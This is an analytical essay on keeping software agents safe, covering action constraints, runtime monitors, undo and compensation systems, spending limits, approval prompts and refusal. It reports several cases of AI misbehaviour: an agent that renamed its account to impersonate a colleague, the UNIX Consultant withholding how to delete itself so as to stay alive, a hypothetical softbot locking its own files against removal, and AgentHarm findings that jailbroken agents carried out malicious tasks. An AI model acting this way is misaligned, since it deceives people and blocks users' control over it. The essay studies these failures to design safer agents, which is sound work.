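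The guardrail can misjudge the condition if its information is wrong or out of date. *Agents as Software* (2026), a research agenda for more reliable agents, proposes that a system allow an action only if its records show that the action's preconditions hold. The records should include where each fact came from, when the system observed it, and whether anything has since made it doubtful. For example, if the user edits `paper.tex` after the softbot archives it, the record of the backup should no longer be enough to permit deletion. Rodney's successors already gave their beliefs expiry times, but a later edit to the file is a better reason to distrust a backup than the backup's age.

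Other rules depend on the order of events, such as "archive a file before deleting it". *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that records what an agent has done and checks each of these rules against the whole record. For each decision, it sends one query to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together.

VIGIL uses temporal rules, which Weld and Etzioni rejected as too slow, but its task is easier. They considered an agent that would prove each action harmless in a general temporal logic, whereas VIGIL only has to determine whether a finite run breaks particular policies. This makes fast checks more plausible, but people still have to choose the right policies. For example, a rule that requires archiving before deletion would allow the agent to archive a paper, rewrite it and then delete the unarchived new version.

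*Agentproof* (2026) provides some evidence that simple temporal rules can express many of the restrictions developers want. It uses the "safety fragment" of temporal logic, which covers rules that something bad must never happen. A small state machine can check each rule. In the disk example, the machine would track whether the agent had archived the file and report a violation if the agent deleted it before then. All 15 practical safety policies in the paper's evaluation fit this fragment. This shows only that the language can express those policies, not whether they prevent enough harm.

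*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) examines the general limits of guardrails, building on earlier work about monitors for ordinary programs. Schneider showed in 2000 that monitors that watch a program and stop it can enforce safety properties. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker found in 2005 that monitors are more powerful if they can also hold back actions and reinsert them later. In the disk example, such a monitor could hold back `rm paper.tex` until the archiving command had finished, which would give a language-model agent something like the 1994 planner's evasion.

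Some of the guarantees in *What Can Be Enforced?* assume fixed tests that the guardrail can apply, such as whether a file has a backup. The paper explicitly does not claim "universal semantic safety". If the test wrongly reports that `paper.tex` is on tape, the guardrail can enforce its rule perfectly and still let the agent delete the user's only copy.

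## Cleaning up, undoing and limiting cost

A softbot has to uncompress a compressed file before printing it, so a dont-disturb constraint on compressed files would make it refuse to print them. Weld and Etzioni meant the restore constraint for such cases. It lets the agent change a condition as long as the condition holds again when the agent has finished. They called an agent "tidy" if it respects all its restore constraints.

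### Why tidiness yields to an order

A plan with n steps and a goal G satisfies restore(C) if:

for every θ: if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

The symbols mean the same as in the dont-disturb formula, so Wₙ describes the world after the last step. Any instance that was true at the start may become false along the way, but it must be true at the end unless the goal entails that it is false.

Suppose a user sets restore(compressed(f)). The softbot may then uncompress her old mail to search it, as long as it compresses the files again. If she orders it to uncompress `thesis.txt`, it may leave that file uncompressed, because her order entails that result. It may also ignore files that other people had already uncompressed.

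Weld and Etzioni judged by intuition that safety constraints should override an order but tidiness constraints should not. A reasonable argument for this is that a softbot that wrongly obeys an order to delete files may lose the user's work for good, whereas a file left uncompressed takes up some disk space until she compresses it with one command.

Their formula is slightly stricter than their explanation. They say the agent should obey the user even if the only way to do so leaves a file uncompressed. Suppose the user orders a printout of a compressed report, and the disk is then too full for `compress` to write its output. The report being printed doesn't entail that it is uncompressed, so the plan breaks the constraint as the formula defines it. The softbot still prints the report, but only because the planning method drops any clean-up it can't achieve.

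### Planning the clean-up

The method has two phases. For the printing job, it works like this:

1. In phase one, the planner looks for a safe way to print the report and ignores restore constraints. It finds a plan to uncompress the report and print it.
2. In phase two, it compares the effects of each step with the restore constraints, using the same test as for dont-disturb constraints. Uncompressing the report breaks restore(compressed(f)).
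3. Since the report was compressed at the start, the planner adds a clean-up goal that it should be compressed again.
4. The command `compress` achieves this goal. Running it before printing would make the file unprintable, so the planner puts it last.
5. The planner then checks `compress` against the constraints too, because cleaning up can make a new mess.

Weld and Etzioni illustrate the last step with an example from a kitchen. Wiping the counter may knock crumbs onto a clean floor, so the agent has to sweep the floor afterwards or catch the crumbs as they fall.

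The method can fail because phase one ignores clean-up. Suppose a softbot needs a figure from an e-mail, and the user has a restore constraint that senders should not have receipts. The softbot could open the message in the mail program, which sends a read receipt, or look in a saved copy on the disk, which doesn't. Phase one may well choose the mail program. Phase two then finds no command to take back the receipt and gives up on the clean-up goal, even though using the saved copy would have met the constraint.

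Weld and Etzioni considered letting the planner go back and change its phase one choices when phase two fails, but warned that this could lead to a search through every way of achieving the goal. In this example the user could avoid the problem with a dont-disturb constraint, which the planner checks in phase one. A restore constraint is a poor choice for a condition that nobody can re-establish.

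Rodney ran commands while still planning, and a language-model agent usually chooses one step at a time, so either could send the receipt before considering how to clean up. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. Instead of finding him in the directory, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It spent 81 turns waiting for a reply, and the account was still renamed when the run ended.

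### Which actions can an agent reverse?

Weld and Etzioni reported that the failure did not arise in the cases they investigated. One reason they gave was that "most actions are reversible". People also design many environments to be easy to tidy, for example by providing commands in pairs or installing dishwashers. Weld and Etzioni conjectured that an agent can usually achieve its clean-up goals in any order, so the extra planning would grow only in proportion to the length of the plan.

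In classical planning, as *POLAR* (2026) explains, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state from before it. For a softbot, it is useful to separate three cases:

| Class | Examples | What the agent needs | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible by an inverse command | Compressing a file; moving a file to an unused name | The inverse command | Usually nothing important |
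| Recoverable only from a prior copy | Overwriting or deleting a file; changing a database record | A copy from before the change, and permission to put it back | Damage to later work, if the copy replaces it |
| Irreversible once another party has seen or acted on it | Sending mail; making a payment; publishing a page | Nothing reverses it, though an apology, refund or correction may help | What people learned or did, plus any fees and delay |

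The same command can belong to different classes depending on which files exist. Moving `draft.txt` to `final.txt` is easy to reverse if `final.txt` did not already exist. If it did, the move may have overwritten the old file, and the user needs a copy to restore it.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classified 536 tools for language-model agents, drawn from 20 suppliers. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labelled 115 as irreversible, 39 as hard to recover from, 18 as allowing compensation at a known cost, and only 31 as fully restorable.

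The researchers prepared these draft labels with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a less reversible class. The figures also count tools rather than uses, and each label is based on the broadest thing a tool can do. A tool that runs any database command may therefore count as irreversible even if people mostly use it for harmless queries. Still, given these figures, it is hard to assume that most actions of today's agents are reversible. The 1994 premise was more plausible for one user's files than for agents that send messages and handle payments.

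According to Waghmare and Sufi, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone has a full record of it, the agent or its user can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log of an agent's actions may meet the first requirement but not the other two.

Whether closing a tab loses unsaved text can depend on the browser and the type of editor. In the researchers' browser tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor. An agent that closes a tab therefore can't tell from the command alone whether it has destroyed the user's draft.

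### Copies, and the work people do afterwards

The usual way to prepare for a mistake is to keep a copy. A snapshot records files or a whole machine at one moment, and a version-control system such as Git stores successive versions, called commits. Either can restore a deleted file if the snapshot or commit included it.

Restoring an old copy can also destroy newer work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, simulated a later edit by someone else, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the later work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both edits had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

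Git's ordinary undo had a similar fault. The command steps back by one commit, so if a contributor had added a commit after the agent's, the undo removed the contributor's commit from the branch and kept the agent's. The contributor's file remained on the disk. Even when the agent's commit was the latest, if it had finished a merge of two versions, the undo restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress. These few cases were chosen deliberately, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

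*EvoUndo* (2026) measured the same difficulty on a larger set, using changes to the software around an agent's language model rather than to a user's files. The task was to undo one change and keep a later one. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 trials because it always erases the later change too. Undo programs written by a language model succeeded in 81.0% of trials when the later change was in a different place and in 43.7% when it was in the same place. Saving only the affected values worked better still, but it requires knowing exactly what a change will affect.

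Other methods postpone the irreversible step. If a softbot moves a file to the trash instead of deleting it, it can move the file back. But the file still takes up space until someone empties the trash, so this would not help a softbot told to reduce disk use. Delayed sending holds a message for a short time so that the user can cancel it. This is useful if she is watching, but not if the softbot sends its mail at midnight with a 30-second delay.

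### Compensation

If an agent can't restore the earlier state, it may be able to make up for the change with another action. Garcia-Molina and Salem developed this idea in 1987 for long database jobs, which they called sagas. Each step has a compensating step, and if the job fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. If an agent booked a flight and then a hotel, it might cancel the hotel and then the flight, though the traveller may still have to pay cancellation fees.

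Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, combine compensation with snapshots. Suppose an agent changes a remote database and writes a local report about the changes. Restoring only the local files would remove the report but leave the database altered. Planarian therefore keeps track of both:

1. It takes a snapshot of the agent's files and running programs between tool calls.
2. Before a database command changes any records, it saves their old values. Afterwards it notes which records the command affected.
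3. It creates a command that would reverse the change and adds it to a log.
4. To go back, it runs the logged commands in reverse order and restores the local snapshot.

The agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt, so it can try something different. In tests on system and database administration, this added 1–3% to the time an agent took to finish a task.

Planarian rejects any remote command that it can't compensate for, and the prototype supports only SQL database commands. It would therefore block an agent from sending mail through it. It also assumes that nobody else changes the part of the database the agent is using, much as Weld and Etzioni assumed that only the agent changes the world.

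### Undo systems for language-model agents

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early design for language-model agents. It argued that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to check its code beforehand. An agent could therefore act first if the user could undo the result.

GoEX offered two kinds of undo. The language model could write a command to reverse its own action, and the system tested that command on a small copy of the database or files. Or the system could keep a database change provisional until the user accepted it, or store file versions in Git. The second kind gives stronger guarantees but takes more resources. The system could make deleting an e-mail reversible by saving a copy first. It could reverse sending a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, only by deleting the message, which people might already have read. Patil and colleagues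 reported no recovery rates.

Later designs often left out such figures too. *Always-On Agents*, a survey published in June 2026, singled out 27 of 435 works on agents' memory and state. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded, how much an agent lost, or what recovery cost.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return its files and working memory to an earlier point, with a note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, agents with this option completed more tasks than agents that kept going, restarted from the beginning, or had a separate safety check on each action. AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. If an agent has paid a bill since the saved point, rewinding leaves the bill paid, and the agent may pay it again unless the note mentions the payment. Wang and colleagues warn of this risk in existing systems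 for saving and restoring agents.

Even without rewinding, an agent can lose track of what it has done. Suppose it pays for a subscription and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If it tries again, the customer may pay twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated such failures in 12 business tasks, using two small language models. With no failure, the agents completed 83.5% of runs. When a confirmation was lost, they recovered in 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. If the system simply repeated the command, it duplicated an effect in 53.3% of trials.

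One remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognize a repeated request and ignore it. Adding one raised recovery from 40% to 100% for a subscription payment and from 65% to 100% for a wire transfer. But the key works only if the service checks it, and half of the 12 tasks used services with no protection against duplicates. Across all the tasks, the improvement was small and could have been due to chance. The results also depend heavily on the fixed retry rules around the models, though two larger commercial models showed a similar gap between their success rates at doing a task and at recovering from a failure.

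Computer-use agents seldom have a snapshot of the programs they operate, so they may have to undo their mistakes themselves. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) put agents into a mistaken state and tested whether they could return to an earlier one. To check, the researchers replayed the rest of a successful run from the state the agent reached. This could reveal a hidden setting that the agent had failed to change back, even if the screen looked right.

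Agents that continued with their task rarely restored the earlier state. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, had limited success, and the open model EvoCUA-32B averaged under 1%. Explicitly directing agents to restore the earlier state raised success by an average of 17.9 percentage points, so they had some ability to do it but rarely did so unprompted. This direction helped less with finishing whole tasks. Sonnet's task success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, which is within the variation between runs, and EvoCUA's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%.

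A perfect undo would still leave many failures unfixed. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the problem was a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

### Limiting what an agent uses up

An agent often cannot recover the money, paper and computing time it uses. Weld and Etzioni regarded waste as a kind of harm and suggested a third constraint, min-consume, under which a "thrifty" agent would achieve its goal using as little of any valuable resource as possible. They did not develop the idea, because it could require the agent to examine every plan.

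Suppose a softbot has found a way to obtain an article for $8. It can check a dont-disturb constraint by looking at this plan alone. To know that $8 is the minimum, it has to rule out cheaper plans, perhaps one that uses a library it hasn't considered. It can abandon any partial plan that already costs $8, which shortens the search, but in the worst case it still has to consider all the others. Weld and Etzioni had objected to utility functions for the same reason.

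Unlike dont-disturb constraints, two min-consume constraints can also conflict. The cheapest way to get the article may be the slowest, in which case no plan minimizes both money and time. Someone then has to decide how much money an hour is worth, which reintroduces the utility function that Weld and Etzioni wanted to avoid.

A budget is much easier to enforce. "Spend no more than $10" is true at the start and must stay true, so it has the same form as a dont-disturb constraint. A simple program can keep a running total and refuse any payment that would take it over the limit. The agent may spend $9 when $2 would have been enough, but the user knows it won't spend more than $10. Wang and colleagues define a task to include such a budget, along with the goal, the conditions to preserve and the actions the agent may take.

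The working Internet Softbot limited cost more crudely. According to Etzioni and Weld, it estimated the cost of a search before trying to identify a person, and asked the user for more details if the cost was high. This required estimating the cost of only one plan rather than comparing all of them.

Developers can now combine several kinds of limit:

| Limit | What it restricts | What it can miss |
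|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The total an agent may spend | A pointless purchase below the cap |
| Rate limit | The number of calls or messages in a given period | One harmful message, or waste that continues slowly |
| Token budget | How much text the language model reads and writes | Money that the agent spends through its tools |
| Time or step limit | The length of a run | An expensive action near the start |

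A limit on steps would have stopped the agent that waited 81 turns for Alex Turner. The limit is hard to choose because errors make a run longer. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a job of 20 operations into one of 80. A limit of 30 would stop some agents that were about to recover, while a limit of 100 would let a stuck agent waste a lot of time. Zhuang and colleagues instead ended a run if the same requirement was the first to fail five times in a row, which is a more direct sign that the agent is stuck.

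Undoing an action doesn't recover the time and tokens used on it, which *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats as permanently lost. An agent that can rewind may use more of both, since it can keep trying. Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on time, steps or tokens in their main tests, so the higher success rates show what rewinding can achieve without those limits.

A strict budget can also prevent a softbot from cleaning up after itself. Suppose a softbot uncompresses 200 old mail files for a search and reaches its limit before it can compress them again. The disk is then fuller than when it started. Weld and Etzioni's method leaves clean-up until last, so a hard limit is most likely to cut off that step. To avoid this, the softbot would have to reserve enough of its budget for recompression before it uncompressed any files.

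## Asking, refusing and intervening

Constraints and budgets help only with problems that somebody foresaw. When an agent is unsure what its user wants, it can ask her. It may also refuse an order it understands, or intervene when she has given no order.

### When a question is worth asking

Etzioni and Weld wanted the Internet Softbot to be "charitable", treating a request as a clue to what the user wants and not as a complete specification. The softbot then has to supply whatever is missing, either by searching or by asking the user. They also wanted it to be "balanced", weighing the effort of finding the information itself against the nuisance of a question.

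They rejected the policy of asking whenever the user gives only a last name. If she wants to send something to Satyanarayanan, there may well be only one person with that name, and the question would annoy her needlessly. The softbot should first check whether the description is ambiguous, as it did with Mitchell, and ask straight away only if checking would take an extensive search.

The way a user words a request can also affect how many questions the softbot asks her and how much it has to search. Suppose she wants to know when Etzioni logs in. To name the machine, she has to know which one he uses, while asking about "any machine" might start an enormous search. Etzioni and Weld found that a partial description, such as any computer-science machine at the University of Washington, worked well because it spared the user endless questions and kept the search small.

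The balanced principle determines who should look something up, but it is less useful when only the user knows the missing fact. For example, no command could reveal which Mitchell she meant. To decide whether to guess, the softbot also has to consider how bad a wrong guess would be.

### The action threshold

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gave a rule for such decisions. Its example was LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft's Outlook mail program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something. Based on this estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or filled in an appointment for her to correct and save. Its classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

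The rule compares four outcomes, where u is utility to the user, A is the action, and G is the goal the agent infers the user may have.

| | She has the goal | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent acts** | u(A,G) | u(A,¬G) |
| **The agent does not act** | u(¬A,G) | u(¬A,¬G) |

If p is the probability that she has the goal, the expected values are:

acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

not acting: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

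Horvitz calls the probability at which these are equal p*. The agent should act if p is above p* and hold back if it is below. Two abbreviations make p* easier to calculate. Let B be the gain from acting when the action is wanted, u(A,G) − u(¬A,G). Let L be the loss from acting when it is unwanted, u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G). Setting the two expected values equal and rearranging gives:

p* × B = (1 − p*) × L, so p* = L / (L + B)

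Only the ratio of L to B matters, so B can be 1. The numbers in the table's examples are illustrative, and others might reasonably choose different ones.

| L | p* | Example of the unwanted action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | Opening a calendar the user did not need |
| 10 | 0.91 | Sending a memo to the wrong person |
| 100 | 0.99 | Deleting the only copy of a paper |

An agent that is 95% sure of the user's wishes should therefore open the calendar and send the memo, but not delete the paper.

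The threshold p* also depends on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises p*. A bigger screen lowers p* because a needless window is less likely to cover her work. Being in a hurry also lowers p* because failing to help then hurts her more.

Being able to undo an action has the same effect as a bigger screen, but a stronger one, so an agent with good backups needs to ask fewer questions. If the softbot archives the paper before deleting it, she might lose a few minutes to a mistake instead of losing the paper. L could then fall from 100 to 0.2, and 95% would be more than enough.

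Horvitz then added the option of asking. A question usually costs less than an unwanted action, but it is worse than simply performing a wanted one. In a simplified version, suppose that a question always costs c and the user always answers correctly. Measured against doing nothing, the expected values become:

acting: pB − (1 − p)L

asking: pB − c

Asking beats doing nothing if p is above c/B, and it beats acting if p is below 1 − c/L. Between these two values lies a middle range in which the agent should ask. With B = 1 and a cheap question (c = 0.05), the ranges are:

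| L | Do nothing if p is below | Ask if p is between | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.9995 | 0.9995 |

So if asking is little trouble, 95% is no longer enough for sending the memo. The middle range disappears if c is more than LB/(L + B). For the calendar that limit is about 0.17, and if c is higher, LookOut should open the calendar or leave it closed without asking. For the paper the limit is 0.99, so almost any question is worth asking.

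If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. If the user ignored a question, it waited, longer when it had been more confident that she wanted help, and then apologized and disappeared. She could also enter her own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

The hard part of applying this rule is estimating its inputs. LookOut estimated one narrow probability and had plenty of examples to learn from. An agent judging whether a user wants a particular file deleted may have no examples. When L is 100 and asking is impossible, estimates of 0.98 and 0.995 lead to opposite decisions, and probably no agent can estimate its user's wishes that precisely. The agent may also get L wrong, for instance by not realizing that a file is the only copy. For drastic actions, then, the rule mostly means asking unless the user's wishes are practically certain.

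### Delegation or direct control

Horvitz was trying to combine direct manipulation and interface agents, two approaches whose supporters had been arguing for years. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated them at two conferences in early 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from those debates.

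Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982. In such an interface, the user points at things on the screen, each action is small, fast and reversible, and the result appears within a tenth of a second. He argued that people feel in control when they understand the display and can predict what it will do, and that they are therefore willing to take responsibility for their actions.

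One of Shneiderman's examples was a display of 4,700 young offenders for a juvenile justice department, arranged by age and by the number of days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. Officials were supposed to decide within 25 days, and the display showed that many cases had taken longer. It also showed odd lines of dots, which his group first took for a bug. Clicking on the dots revealed young people from one county who had come in on the same day on the same drug charge. Shneiderman thought it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate everything a person can notice in such a display.

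He complained that words like "intelligent" misled designers into neglecting the interface. He also thought that programs that pretended to be people deceived users and made it less clear who was responsible for computer failures, which in his view are caused by either programmers or operators. Experience with cockpits and nuclear control rooms showed that in an emergency people switch off an automatic system if they can't predict what it will do, even if it might have helped them. He was also disturbed that the organizers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include the supervision of agents as a topic.

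Maes replied that computing had changed since the invention of direct manipulation. Users once knew where every file was because they had put it there. Now they often had little training and far more to keep track of, and they were using a network that other people changed all the time. Maes argued that people with too much to do eventually have to delegate. She would not repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for repairs. She gave a mechanic the job and control over the details, which saved her time. She accepted that she would never learn about cars this way, but she preferred to learn other things.

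Her group had built Kasbah, a marketplace in which agents bought and sold second-hand goods for their users and haggled over the price. A user could tell an agent to offer a CD at $12, accept no less than $9, and hold out for a higher price until near the end of two months.

Maes did not want agents to replace direct manipulation. She thought users still needed a good interface, and had to be able to bypass the agent and understand what it did and its limits. She agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but didn't see why this was more of a problem for agents than for other software.

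By the end, they had moved closer together. Shneiderman accepted programs that adapt out of sight, such as one that decides where on the disk to store a file, as long as what the user sees stays predictable. Maes agreed that the most successful agents so far had been nearly invisible. She attributed much of their disagreement to the people they studied, since he worked mainly with professionals who had well-organized data and she worked with occasional web users.

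The most important exchange for softbots came when someone in the audience asked about medical systems and cockpits. Maes answered that she had deliberately chosen applications in which errors do little harm, because it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. A bad suggestion for a web page wastes a moment. In Horvitz's terms, she had chosen problems with a small L. Her case for delegation is convincing for those problems, but it doesn't automatically extend to an agent that can delete files or send mail. Kasbah did handle money, but the lowest price a user would accept limited that user's losses.

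Shneiderman's alternative, direct manipulation, also fails to help people who have no time for a job. It is safe largely because each step is small and reversible, but someone still has to take every step. People now hand whole jobs to agents, much as Maes expected. It is still unclear whether they keep the understanding and control that she considered essential.

Shneiderman later told a story about responsibility. A colleague had photographed the debate with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and almost every picture was unusable because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, but thought the photographer might share the blame as its direct user, and the manufacturer might too, for a design that gave no warning. It is just as unclear how to divide the blame when an agent deletes the wrong file.

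### What users do with approval prompts

Many agents ask permission before they act, to keep the user in control. An approval prompt gives the user less control than Shneiderman had in mind, because the user sees a proposed command and not its result.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some evidence of how people use approval prompts. It covers Claude Code, a programming agent that requires the user to approve each action unless the user turns on automatic approval.

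New Claude Code users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, which summarizes the same research. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

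These two trends are compatible. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing one, but a user who has turned the prompts off can only interrupt it. Some people may therefore be moving from checking actions beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which more goes wrong, and this would raise the interruption rate even if they watched no more closely than before.

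The rise in automatic approval may reflect growing trust, but Anthropic points out that manual approval is the default, so part of the rise may come from users changing their settings to suit preferences they already had.

Users can realistically watch the agent for most of this work, since the median turn, in which the agent works on one request, lasted about 45 seconds. But turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and few people will watch a terminal for that long.

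None of these figures shows how carefully people read. A session with manual approval could belong to someone who studies each command or to someone who presses "yes" without looking, and the value of the prompt depends on the difference. Suppose a user reads only a fraction r of the prompts and approves the rest blindly. Asking is then better than acting only if:

(1 − p) × r × L > c

Suppose an agent is 99% sure the user wants an action, the loss if it is wrong is L = 10, and the nuisance of a prompt is c = 0.05. Asking prevents an expected loss of 0.1 if she reads every prompt, but it isn't worth the nuisance if she reads fewer than half. More prompts probably make this worse, since a person who has approved 50 harmless commands in a row has little reason to study the next one. If an agent asks about everything, its questions may therefore protect the user less than if it asked only about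 deletions, payments and mail.

Full automatic approval makes the opposite mistake of treating every action as if L were small, so `ls` and `rm` both run without a question. The user can still interrupt, but this works only if the harmful action is slow or reversible. If she notices the agent rewriting the wrong part of a program, she can stop it and restore the earlier version, but she can't stop an e-mail that has already gone. How experienced programmers use Claude Code is therefore a poor guide to how much freedom an agent should have with somebody's bank account.

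Anthropic interprets its results as a sign that people give models less freedom than the models can handle, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". It cites an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that this figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works alone. A bigger problem with using the estimate to argue for autonomy is that it assumes a success rate of 50%. If the result is what the user wants only half the time, acting without asking is worthwhile only when L is smaller than B. That may be true of a draft she can throw away, but hardly of a change to a company's live database. Newer models can do longer tasks, but at a 50% success rate the same condition applies.

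### How UCEgo decided to refuse

Asking a question is useful when the agent doesn't know what the user wants. Sometimes the agent should say no even when it does know. Etzioni and Weld acknowledge in a footnote that the best response to an unethical or dangerous request may be to change it or refuse it.

The UNIX Consultant, the help system that answered questions in English, had a worked-out procedure for refusing. UCEgo, the part of it that chose its goals, could adopt the user's goal or reject it. When a user asked how to crash the system, it proceeded as Wilensky and colleagues describe:

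1. Another part of the program inferred from the question that the user wanted to crash the system.
2. Because UC had the role of a consultant, UCEgo adopted its usual goal, that the user should know what she had asked.
3. UC also had a standing goal of preserving the system. A rule detected that a crash conflicted with this, and UCEgo adopted the goal of preventing one.
4. According to UC's model of the user, she did not know how to crash the system. UCEgo could therefore prevent the crash by keeping her from finding out, and it adopted that goal as well.
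5. UCEgo now had the goal that she should know and the goal that she should not. A further rule detected the conflict and started a procedure for abandoning the less important goal.
6. The procedure looked for a ranking of the two goals, then of the goals they came from, and finally of UC's "themes", the basic roles and drives behind all its goals. The theme of staying alive ranked above the theme of being a consultant, so UCEgo gave up the goal of telling her.

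UC's refusal is understandable, and anyone who disagreed with the ranking could change it. But the ranking mattered only if a rule detected a conflict, and UC had only a few rules about threats to its survival. It also treated the question as proof of a bad intention, though a new system administrator might ask how people crash the system in order to prevent it.

The same kind of calculation as Horvitz's shows what UC left out. Let q be the probability that the person asking means harm, V the value of an answer to an honest person, and H the harm done by answering a malicious one. Refusing is better if:

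q > V / (V + H)

If H is 100 times V, the program should refuse once q passes about 0.01, even though it then turns away roughly 99 honest people for each malicious one. If the answer is in the manual anyway, H is small and refusing does little good. UC's fixed ranking of themes did not depend on q or H.

Chin (1988), in *Intelligent Agents as a Basis for Natural Language Interfaces*, argues that a program must be an intelligent agent with its own goals to reject unethical requests. In his detailed example, a user asks, "How can I delete UC?" UCEgo has a conflicting goal of preserving the UC program, so it withholds the answer. Refusing in order to protect itself is not quite the same as refusing to do wrong, since there is nothing unethical about deleting a program one no longer needs.

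Asimov ranked a robot's own survival last, below obedience, whereas UCEgo ranked it above helping the user. This did little harm in UC, which could only withhold an answer that the user could look up elsewhere. A softbot with the same ranking and some effectors might, for example, change the permissions on its own files so that the user couldn't remove it.

### Refusing harmful tasks

UC refused requests based on their purpose, while the planner with dont-disturb constraints refused based on the effects of each command. Checking effects would not stop a swindler who asked a softbot to find the addresses of elderly people and send each a friendly letter about an investment, because every command in that plan is ordinary and the harm lies in the purpose of the letters.

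*AgentHarm*, a test that Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2024, gave language-model agents 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. The agents used simulated tools, so their actions couldn't hurt anyone. The test measured whether an agent refused and, if it didn't, how much of the task it completed, since an agent that agrees to commit fraud but does it badly causes less damage than a competent one.

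Leading models of the time complied with many of the requests even without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). Simple jailbreak templates made them comply more often, and the agents could still carry out tasks with several steps. This mattered because developers had mostly tested refusal in chatbots, and a model that refuses to explain a fraud may still commit one when given a list of tasks to do with tools.

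Companies have since replaced the models in that test, so its scores don't show how often current agents refuse. A refusal rate is also hard to interpret alone, because an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score on malicious tasks but be useless. A good test therefore also needs similar but harmless requests.

### Vigilance

An agent that refuses a task leaves the user free to do it herself. Weld and Etzioni also considered a "vigilant" agent, which would prevent a human from harming herself. They took the idea from the part of Asimov's First Law about harm through inaction, and pointed out that computers already had a primitive form of vigilance in messages such as "Do you really want to delete all your files?"

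The threshold shows why such messages are usually questions. Suppose that one deletion in 200 is a mistake, and that preventing a mistake is worth 50 times the trouble of blocking a deletion the user intended. The computer should then block a deletion only if the probability of a mistake is above 1/51, or about 0.02, and here it is only 0.005. But suppose a question is a tenth as much trouble as a wrongful block. If a wrongful block counts as 1 unit of trouble, asking has an expected benefit of 0.005 × 50 = 0.25 units and causes 0.1 units of trouble, so the computer should ask, at least if the user reads the question.

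Weld and Etzioni suggested how to extend their constraints to other people. Each constraint would get an extra argument for whose behaviour it covers. In their notation, the rule about unarchived files could become:

dont-disturb(Sam, written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The softbot would then try to stop Sam from deleting any file that is not on tape. If the rule said "self" instead of "Sam", it would cover only the softbot, as before, and if it said "everyone", the softbot would try to stop any user of the system from deleting such files. A restore constraint could similarly make the softbot tidy up after other people.

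They immediately raised three objections to their own suggestion:

- **Unknown goals.** The softbot has no record of what other people are trying to do, so its tidying could undo something they want. It also can't easily tell when they have finished. If Sam uncompresses a file to work on it, the softbot might compress it again while he is getting coffee.
- **Annoyance.** Weld and Etzioni conjectured that users would find vigilance extremely annoying.
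- **Endless watching.** A softbot with incomplete information can never be sure that nobody is about to do something dangerous. It might turn down useful work and spend all its time checking.

If a softbot always puts preventing harm ahead of following orders, and there is always some harm it might discover by looking, it will keep watching and never get to the user's request. This objection is weaker when a program can intercept the dangerous command. A check built into `rm` runs only when somebody runs `rm`, so no softbot has to monitor the file system. But such a check can't catch harm that doesn't pass through one known command, such as a user slowly giving away too much information in her letters.

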